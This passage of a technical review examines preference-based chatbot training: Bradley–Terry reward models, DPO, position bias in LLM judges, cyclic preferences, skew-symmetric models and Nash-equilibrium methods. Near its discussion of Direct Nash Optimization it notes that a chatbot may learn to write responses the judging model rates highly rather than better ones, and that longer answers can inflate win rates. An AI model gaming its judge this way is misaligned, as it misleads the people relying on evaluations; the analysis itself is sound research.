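*HRLAIF* (2024) queries the judge with the responses in both orders, averages each response's scores, and records only which average is higher. Tang and Feng report in *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) that many academic studies score several responses with an existing reward model and keep only the best and worst as a training pair.

### The same assumption without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the equation for the best policy for the reward gives

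$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the policy's probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards. The Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B then depends only on the policy:

$$L\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_0(A\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_0(B\mid x)}\right).$$

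DPO trains the chatbot to maximize the probability of the observed labels under this formula. Each response still has a single score, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the chatbot has become to write it. If no assignment of one score to each response fits the judge's verdicts, DPO cannot fit them either.

DPO can also overfit more easily. When the only verdict on a pair favours A, the likelihood keeps rising as B's probability falls towards zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the penalty only at the optimum, not during training.

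### One comparison per response

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward models with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models were compared 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A typical reward-model data set has $N$ responses and only $N/2$ comparisons, so each response appears once, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for each. Reward modeling is still possible because the network computes every score from features of the text, so a verdict on one response also affects the scores of similar responses.

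Sun and colleagues justify the logistic curve by imagining that a random human annotator judges each comparison. Each annotator is consistent, and the randomness comes from differences between annotators. A single LLM judge lacks this source of randomness. If it always prefers A to B, the correct reward gap between them is infinite, and the reward model's finite gap mostly reflects how well the model can predict the verdict. Suppose the reward model can distinguish two responses only by their level of detail, and the judge picks the more detailed one in 73% of such pairs. The gap will be about 1, even if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

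Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that a binary label gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, which the model has to infer by generalising between comparisons. They add a signal of strength, such as how quickly an annotator answered. In tests on artificial data, their method matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit using 61% to 83% of the comparisons. An LLM judge's probabilities might provide a similar signal, although position effects distort them.

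Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough to pick the best of several finished responses, but under the penalised objective, the size of the reward gap between responses determines how far the policy moves.

Cycles are also hard to see in sparse data. A prompt with two responses has only one pair, which can't form a cycle, and neither can pairs derived from ratings. Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of new verdicts for which it gives the winner a higher reward. An accuracy of 70% could be due to an erratic judge, a pattern the network failed to learn, or cyclic preferences.

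Some test sets cannot contain cycles because of how they were labelled. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four preference data sets and measured accuracies of 74% to 82% on UltraFeedback pairs. They had relabelled those pairs with another reward model, which gives each response a single score, so the labels could not form a cycle. To look for cycles, a developer has to collect verdicts on every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, preferably in both orders.

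### When comparison data fit a reward

Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition for a Bradley–Terry reward to exist. Let $P(x,y,y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen training example has prompt $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$. Some reward reproduces all the preferences in the data exactly when there is a positive function $h$ such that

$$h(x,y')\,P(x,y,y')=h(x,y)\,P(x,y',y)$$

for every pair that the data compare. The reward is then $\ln h$.

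When a judge compares two responses sampled from a chatbot, how often the chatbot writes each response affects both probabilities equally, so it cancels from their ratio. The ratio is then the judge's odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$, and the condition reduces to the product rule.

Some data sets satisfy the condition without any judge. Suppose a developer samples every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one, independently for each prompt. If the strong model writes $y$ with probability $p_+(y\mid x)$ and the weak model with probability $p_-(y\mid x)$, the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are

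$$\frac{p_+(y\mid x)\,p_-(y'\mid x)}{p_+(y'\mid x)\,p_-(y\mid x)},$$

and the reward is $\ln\big(p_+(y\mid x)/p_-(y\mid x)\big)$. For example, if the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the weak model with 20%, 30% and 50%, A has odds of 2.5 to 1 against B, B has the same odds against C, and A has odds of 6.25 to 1 against C. The product rule holds exactly.

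But this reward measures how typical a response is of the strong model, which may differ from its quality. If the strong model uses more bullet points, responses with bullet points get a higher reward. So even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse result that any preferences with a Bradley–Terry reward could have come from independently drawn winners and losers. They warn that the model may not fit if each winner is an edited version of the loser, because the two are then strongly dependent. But dependence alone doesn't make the model fit badly. For example, if A is always an edit of B, and B an edit of C, the data contain no comparison of A with C that could contradict the scores.

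### A reward fitted to a cycle

Suppose a judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60%, and C to A 70%. A, B and C could be three responses to one prompt or three styles of answer that recur across many prompts. The rates add up to 2.2, which is more than random switching between rankings can produce. The example is deliberately severe, since strict cycles are uncommon in the verdicts researchers have studied.

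With equally many comparisons per pair, the best-fitting rewards are 0.28 for A, 0.14 for C and −0.41 for B.

| Pair | Judge's rate | Rate the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 67% |
| B over C | 60% | 37% |
| C over A | 70% | 47% |

Each prediction is 23 percentage points too low, and two of the three predicted winners are wrong. A ranks first because its average win rate against the other two is 60%, compared with 55% for C and 35% for B. Without a penalty, the best policy always answers A, which loses to C 70% of the time.

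An ordinary evaluation might count this as a success. If the starting policy gives each answer a third of the time, always answering A beats it 57% of the time, more than always answering B or C would. The reward model correctly ranks A highest by average win rate against the starting policy, but A can still lose to a particular alternative.

Held-out accuracy suggests a problem but doesn't identify it. The reward model agrees with 53% of new verdicts. The ranking C, A, B would agree with 67%, and a predictor that picks the majority winner of each pair separately would agree with 73%. A developer who sees only the 53% may conclude that the judge is very noisy.

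The usual penalty keeps the policy from always answering A. The next table shows the best policy when the starting policy gives each answer a third of the time.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | A | B | C | How often C beats the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (no change) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 53% |
| 1 | 42% | 21% | 37% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.1% | 20% | 66% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

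DPO would produce the same policies if the network could represent them and training reached the optimum. The penalty doesn't correct the rewards, and how much it helps depends on the starting policy. If that policy answers C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 produces a policy that answers C 67% of the time and A 33%. An equilibrium policy, by contrast, depends only on the judge's choice rates.

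Keeping only the best and worst responses would hide the problem. If a reward model with these scores selected the training pair, it would keep A and B and discard C. The judge picks A over B 90% of the time, so the label would look reliable, and the data would not show that C usually beats A.

### How display order gets into the reward

How position effects distort rewards depends on how the pipeline orders the responses. If the order is random for each pair, they act as label noise. For the earlier judge with a position effect of 2 and a score gap of 1, the label names the better response 61% of the time, compared with 73% without the effect. When the pipeline asks only once per pair, the random order determines the label of every pair on which the judge contradicts itself after a swap. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found such contradictions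 in up to about half of pairs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when responses differ little in quality. If so, the noise mainly affects close pairs.

Showing responses in a fixed order does more harm when the order depends on their source. Suppose a developer always shows a revised answer first and the original second, and the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. The reward model will assign an extra 0.85 to whatever distinguishes revised answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that multiplies the odds of a revised-style answer by nearly 5,000. Collecting more verdicts in the same order makes the estimate of this extra reward more precise but doesn't correct it. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a method in which one model repeatedly revises answers and judges the revisions, alternates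 the positions for this reason.

Fixed orders can also distort benchmarks for reward models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that changing the order of the responses changed the judge RRM-7B's score on one benchmark by 46.2 points. Swapping every pair would have left the overall score nearly unchanged if the correct answers had been evenly split between the two slots, so the original order must have put the correct answer in one slot more often than the other. The paper's proposed method randomises the order whenever it collects rewards for training.

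The analysis of order-averaging by Cai and colleagues implies that soft labels averaged over both orders compress the reward gaps, as do random-order verdicts. Because the training loss is linear in the label, both kinds of label lead to the same reward given unlimited data, provided the judge's stated probabilities match how often it makes each choice. The soft labels make the reward estimate less noisy.

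Uniform compression has the same effect as a larger penalty weight, so a developer can undo it by lowering $\beta$. Compression matters more when the position effect varies between types of prompt. Suppose the judge has a position effect of 2 on coding prompts and none on writing prompts. A true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.45 for coding and stays at 1 for writing. With $\beta=0.25$, training multiplies the odds of the better response by 6 for coding and by 55 for writing, so the chatbot improves less on coding even though the judge's underlying preferences are equally strong.

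Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that averaging works in practice. Their largest judge preferred the same slot in both orders on 18% of pairs, and their smallest on 56%. Yet people preferred the model trained with the smallest judge to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest. The comparison covers just one task, and the two judges differed in more than their position effects.

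Pipelines that avoid comparisons can have order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that pick a rating from a written list of options. Reordering the options changed which response got the top rating on roughly a quarter of prompts.

### Filtering and softening labels

If inconsistent verdicts are mostly noise, removing them before training should help. *ELSPR*, by Yu and colleagues, tested this by training a judge instead of a chatbot. Filtering the verdicts made the new judge more consistent but barely improved its agreement with people. The filter ranks the responses within each inconsistent group by number of wins and keeps only the verdicts that match the ranking. In a simple three-way cycle, every response has one win, so the filter treats all three pairs as ties and deletes their verdicts, even if the cycle reflects a real preference.

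In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots, but first had several judges compare every pair of responses in groups of four. They found cycles in 5% to 9% of groups, depending on the judge (5.0% for GPT-5.2). They attribute these cycles to random errors, which is plausible because even a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model produces some cycles.

Qwen3-32B compared responses to 1,000 prompts for training. The method ranks each group of responses to fit most of the verdicts, drops the verdicts that contradict the ranking, and rewards each response by its remaining wins minus losses. Qwen3-14B was trained five times with this reward and five times with each of the others, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained models on Arena-Hard.

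| Reward from the same kind of verdicts | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 49.1 |
| Win rate, nothing removed | 51.6 |
| Verdicts removed at random | 51.6 |
| Contradictory verdicts reversed | 51.0 |
| Plackett–Luce (Bradley–Terry extended to rankings) | 51.5 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 |
| Contradictory verdicts removed | 52.9 |

Scores typically varied by about one point between runs, so the 1.3-point gain over plain win rates is about two standard errors, and the lead over HodgeRank could easily be due to chance. In another experiment with the same judge prompt, the method scored 51.8 instead of 52.9, a difference almost as large as its gain over win rates. The method beat win rates by 0.8 to 1.7 points with all four judge prompts that Liu and colleagues tried. The evidence suggests that filtering helps slightly, but it doesn't favour any particular filtering method.

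These results also don't show how to handle real cycles. When a group is just a three-way cycle, plain win rates give all three responses the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. The filter has to drop one of the three verdicts to produce an order. Every response has one win and one loss, so the chatbot learns a preference that depends on an arbitrary choice of which verdict to drop.

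Fewer cycles don't necessarily mean better labels. Of the four prompts, the one with cycles in the fewest groups (2.3%) was also the least accurate (76.8%), while the most accurate (85.7%) had cycles in 6.7% of groups. Liu and colleagues explain that a cautious judge declares more ties, which leaves fewer verdicts to form a cycle.

Other filters target doubtful labels in general. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared existing labels with the scores of a separate reward model, which matched about 75% of the labels in UltraFeedback. Removing the pairs that didn't match improved DPO training of Llama and Qwen models on almost all benchmarks. This may work because the removed labels are wrong. But the filter also keeps verdicts that can be explained by a single score for each response, so the remaining data will fit the Bradley–Terry model better whatever the judge's preferences were.

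With human labels, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) removed the pairs on which annotators were least confident. DPO on the remaining pairs did modestly better on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, but slightly worse on its raw win rate.

A softer option is to keep doubtful pairs but give them less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a prompt that asked for a single category number. The response labelled as better gave the right number, then added a long series of unrelated problems, some with wrong answers. The method gave this label a weight of about 0.04. This illustrates how the weighting works, but one chosen example can't establish how often the weights are right.

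Reversing a suspect label is riskier than dropping it, because a wrong reversal teaches the opposite of the correct preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked the reversals chosen by two older reward models against human judgment, and people agreed with only 57% of one model's reversals and 61% of the other's.

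## Training on preferences without a single score

Filtering out contradictory verdicts can discard real preferences. The alternative is to learn how often the judge prefers each response over each of the others, and train the chatbot on those preferences instead of a single score for each response.

### Models that can represent a cycle

The most direct replacement for a reward model is a network that reads the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that the first is better. An LLM judge is already such a network. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) suggest starting from one and refining it on human comparisons. They also point out that, with enough data, the network's predictions don't depend on how often each pair was compared, whereas a reward model's scores do when no single score fits the preferences.

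One drawback is that comparing every pair of 30 responses takes 435 runs, while scoring them with a reward model takes 30. Another is that the output depends on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, note that shuffling the order during training doesn't fully fix this. Averaging A's log-odds over both orders would fix it, but would take twice as many runs.

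Zhang and colleagues' own General Preference Model avoids both problems. It reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but outputs a list of numbers instead of one. In the smallest version, response A gets two numbers, $a_A$ and $b_A$, and the log-odds that A beats B are

$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}=a_A b_B-b_A a_B.$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the log-odds, giving $a_B b_A-b_B a_A$. A formula with this property is called skew-symmetric. It ensures that the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A always add to 100%. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the log-odds reduce to $a_A-a_B$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

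Two numbers per response are enough to represent the cycle in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. For example, A can have the numbers (1, 0), B (0, 2.20) and C (−0.18, −0.85). The log-odds are then 2.20 for A over B, 0.40 for B over C and 0.85 for C over A, which match the three rates. Using more numbers per response adds terms of the same form, and with enough terms the model can reproduce any table of log-odds.

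To test this, Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback by judging each pair of responses on a different aspect, such as honesty or helpfulness. Their model predicted every label correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model got 50% to 63% right. No ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle. The result confirms that the model can learn cycles but doesn't show whether judges' preferences contain them.

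On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the new model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% when built on a small Gemma model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% when built on a larger Llama model. Each test item is a single pair of responses, so the gains can't come from representing cyclic preferences.

Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, apply a similar idea to tables of results between fixed contestants, such as the models on a leaderboard. They find the skew-symmetric table of log-odds that makes the results most probable, while limiting the sum of its singular values, a measure of its complexity, to prevent overfitting. Any local optimum of this search is also a global one, and no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. In their best-predicting model of professional StarCraft II matches, over 70% of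 triples of players violate stochastic transitivity. They counted a violation when a player does at least as well against K as against J, although K usually beats J. This is closer to a violation of the strong form of transitivity than to a cycle. They didn't test LLM judges.

### Adding a score back

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness in the skew-symmetric model. Its smallest version, which uses two numbers per response, can't represent a cycle among A, B and C when a fourth response, D, beats all three. The two numbers give each response a position around a centre, and a response beats every other response that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. If D beats A, B and C, all three must lie within the same half-turn, so they can't form a cycle.

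Four numbers per response are enough for this example, because one pair can represent the cycle and the other pair can represent D's lead. Huang and colleagues claim that no fixed count is enough for every cycle, but their proof rules out only one way of placing the responses, and another placement would often fit the same win rates. The claim does hold if the model has to reproduce the exact win rates of a complicated enough cycle. For example, if five responses are arranged in a ring and each beats the next two 70% of the time, reproducing those rates requires all four numbers, and no sixth response can then beat all five.

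Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score $r$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}=(r_A-r_B)+(a_A b_B-b_A a_B).$$

The model limits the size of the second part, so a large enough score always puts D ahead. Huang and colleagues compared the three kinds of model on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. The table shows each model's average accuracy at its best list length.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Skew-symmetric | Hybrid |
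|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These gains are about as large as the effects of minor design choices. For instance, removing the length constraint from a larger Llama hybrid raised its accuracy by 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's lead on questions with several correct answers, but the percentages imply that it led its closest rival by one question out of 102. The benchmark also doesn't test whether cycles matter, because an accurate single score could pick the best of four responses every time.

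The second part of the model is purely cyclic, leaving the ranking entirely to $r$, only if the lists average to zero across responses. In the Gemma hybrid they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the second part also gave some responses an advantage over the average opponent.

### The preference game

Without a single score, "the response with the highest reward" no longer defines a goal for training. Munos and colleagues define one with a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and the judge picks the better answer. If $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ wins against $\pi'$, the goal is

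$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is the equilibrium policy, whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls it the minimax winner. It always exists if policies can choose at random, and because the game is symmetric, it wins at least half the time against every opponent. If a single score fits the judge's preferences, the equilibrium policy gives the response with the highest score.

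We can solve the 90%, 60%, 70% cycle by hand. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of answering A, B and C. Against an opponent that always answers A, C's win rate is 20 points above 50% and B's is 40 points below. These balance when $20c=40b$, so $c=2b$. Against an opponent that always answers B, A's 40-point advantage must balance C's 10-point disadvantage, so $c=4a$. The equilibrium policy therefore answers A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7.

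Training on the reward model fitted to this cycle led to a policy that always answers A, and so loses to C 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy wins exactly half the time against every mixture of A, B and C, including a starting policy that gives each answer a third of the time. Always answering A beats that starting policy 57% of the time. A benchmark that compares each trained model with the starting model would therefore rank the reward-trained model higher and show no improvement for the equilibrium policy.

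The solution also depends on what the players maximise. Zhang and colleagues' training method uses average log-odds instead of win rates. In this cycle, the equilibrium policy for log-odds gives answer A about 12% of the time, B 25% and C 64%. A policy that always gives B beats it 52% of the time.

### What the equilibrium does not guarantee

The 50% guarantee applies only to this judge's verdicts, not to answer quality. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, the equilibrium policy always gives the longest answer. The game also requires the chances that A beats B and that B beats A to add up to 100%, so if the judge favours one slot, we have to balance the display orders first.

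Users may also not want random answers. In the cycle, a user who asks the same question twice will get two different answers 57% of the time. That may be acceptable for a poem, but not for a medical dose, where choosing an answer at random only hides the judge's failure to identify the correct one.

Munos and colleagues defend choosing answers at random with an example of three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the first answer if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and always gives the second if that group is slightly larger. The equilibrium policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases, so small errors in estimating the groups' sizes hardly affect it.

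This stability depends on the cycle. Swamy and colleagues motivate their method with an example in which raters are evenly split between two options, and a tiny error in a reward model makes a policy choose one of them almost every time. The equilibrium has the same flaw, because if the estimated preference is 51% to 49%, the equilibrium policy always picks the option with 51%. The raters who prefer the other option never get it.

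### How training can reach it

Swamy and colleagues prove that a single model can find the equilibrium by playing against itself. At each step, it writes several responses to a prompt, the judge compares them in pairs, and each response's win rate becomes its reward. In the example, A has the highest win rate when the responses start with equal shares, so training makes A more common. C then does better because it beats A, and once C is common, B does better. The policy may keep cycling this way, but its average over all steps approaches the equilibrium.

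Using that average would mean storing every past version of the model and picking one at random for each answer. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls this prohibitive for large language models. Munos and colleagues instead have the model play against a mixture of itself and the starting policy, and add the usual penalty for moving away from that policy. They prove that the latest version converges, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game. In our cycle, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting policy that gives each answer equally often, the equilibrium policy answers A 28% of the time, B 20% and C 52%. Answer C beats this policy 54% of the time.

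In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, the best model trained this way beat a reward-trained model in 60% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2 Large. They say the experiment wasn't meant to show which method is better, because the two pipelines used different learned models. Their full table of results covers 14 models, and the only cycles among them have win rates between 50% and 51.2%. One model beats all the others, so on these pooled results, players in a game of choosing the better model could always pick that one and wouldn't need to randomise.

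### Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines this game with the DPO formula. In theory, each round starts by giving every response a reward equal to its expected win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$r_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

The new policy is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta},$$

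where $\eta$ is a penalty weight. The method fits this policy directly, as DPO does, without separate reinforcement learning. Each response still has one reward per round, but the rewards change as the policy changes. When the policy gives A, B and C equally often, A has the highest reward. When it always answers A, C does. The average policy over all rounds can therefore approach the equilibrium of a cycle, which a fixed reward can't do.

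Estimating these win rates by pairwise comparison would take about 1.9 million judge verdicts for UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts, with six responses per prompt and both display orders. The practical version, which Tsai and colleagues re-implemented, needs only about 64,000 rating requests. For each prompt, GPT-4o reads five responses from the chatbot and one of its own, and rates each from 0 to 6. A response rated at least 5 forms a training pair with any response rated at least two points lower. The required gap drops to one point if the chatbot's response beats GPT-4o's. An ordinary DPO update then trains the chatbot on these pairs, and the whole process runs three times.

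These ratings reintroduce a single score, so, as with UltraFeedback's ratings, the training data can't contain cycles, even if the judge might have produced them by comparing pairs directly. Each prompt also gets new responses in only one round, so the method never recalculates a prompt's rewards as the policy changes. The method therefore reduces to repeated DPO on fresh responses.

The method may still be a good way to train a chatbot. Tsai and colleagues measured the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o:

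| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 2,237 |
| DPO on existing UltraFeedback responses | 37.0% | 2,173 |
| Direct Nash Optimization, round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 |
| Round 3, rated by Llama 3.1 70B instead | 40.1% | 3,185 |

Each result comes from one training run. GPT-4o was the annotator, judge and opponent, so the chatbot may have learned to write responses that GPT-4o rates highly rather than to write better. Changing the annotator to Llama 3.1 70B reduced the gain from 13.6 to 8.4 points, but GPT-4o was still the judge, so the gain may have shrunk because Llama's ratings were worse or because they matched GPT-4o's ratings less closely.

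In a separate set of runs, removing GPT-4o's responses from the candidates lowered the final win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, about the same as ordinary DPO's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger model's responses. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the method handles intransitive preferences.

### Are cycles inevitable?

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) make the strongest theoretical argument against rewards. They require only that a reward rank the majority's choice higher in every pair, not that it predict the win rates. If there are no exact ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

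They then prove that such cycles are almost certain when a fixed panel of at least three labellers ranks enough responses. In their model, each response has a positive weight, and each labeller builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of at least one cycle among $n$ responses is at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

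Under this model, a Bradley–Terry reward can still represent the wider population, because the probability that a randomly drawn labeller prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry equation. The cycles come from asking only a few labellers about many responses of similar quality. If the weights differ, asking enough people would remove the cycles for any fixed set of responses. The theorem applies directly when only the panel members' preferences matter, as with a three-person committee.

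The equilibrium policy can also give a single fixed answer when some responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, it does so exactly when one response beats every other by majority, as D does in the earlier example. More generally, the equilibrium only uses responses from the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. Under the same labeller model, an overall winner becomes less likely as the number of responses, $n$, grows. With three labellers, the chance falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many responses roughly halve it.

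Rewards and equilibria can also select different responses when preferences contain no cycle. In an example by Liu and colleagues, two of five labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so the equilibrium policy always answers C. A reward model trained equally on all pairs scores A highest, because A wins 70% of its comparisons on average and C wins 60%. Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure of the reward, but A is a reasonable compromise, since two labellers rank C last and nobody ranks A last. Whether the majority's favourite should win is a question of values, which collecting more preference data can't settle.

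### The case for one score

A single score takes little compute and is easy to use. To choose the best of 30 finished responses, we score each one and take the highest. A skew-symmetric model takes only slightly more compute to run, but if its predictions contain a cycle, we still need a rule for choosing a winner. The obvious rule is to choose the response with the highest average win rate, but that again gives each response a single score.

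A single score also prevents a model from learning cycles that are only noise. Reliable strict cycles are uncommon in order-averaged verdicts, so a more flexible model has little real structure to learn and can easily fit chance patterns instead. On Arena votes, such models predicted held-out votes barely better than single-score models did, and they did worse on new pairs.

Training results don't settle the question either, because they depend on another LLM judge and on how that judge treats answer length. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with their method, using either a Bradley–Terry reward model or their skew-symmetric model. After three rounds, GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval.

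| Source of training signal | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| Skew-symmetric, 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| Skew-symmetric, 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The skew-symmetric model had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons across rounds, model sizes and two training methods. With answer length controlled, it had the lower win rate in ten of the 12. Its raw advantage may therefore come mostly from longer answers.

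Huang and colleagues report better results for their hybrid. With a 2B preference model, the trained chatbot scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the skew-symmetric model. This result used a schedule that, in round $t$, multiplies the score part by $1+1/\sqrt t$ and the cyclic part by $1-1/\sqrt t$. The first round therefore uses only the score, and in the third round the cyclic part has 42% of its normal weight while the score part has 158%. The hybrid also beat both alternatives without the schedule, but it did best with the schedule, which gives less weight to the part designed to represent cycles.

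None of these studies included a fair test, which would train two chatbots on the same pairwise verdicts, one with a single score and one without, using prompts on which the judge's preferences reliably form cycles. A different judge would then compare the chatbots' answers, using answers of similar length.
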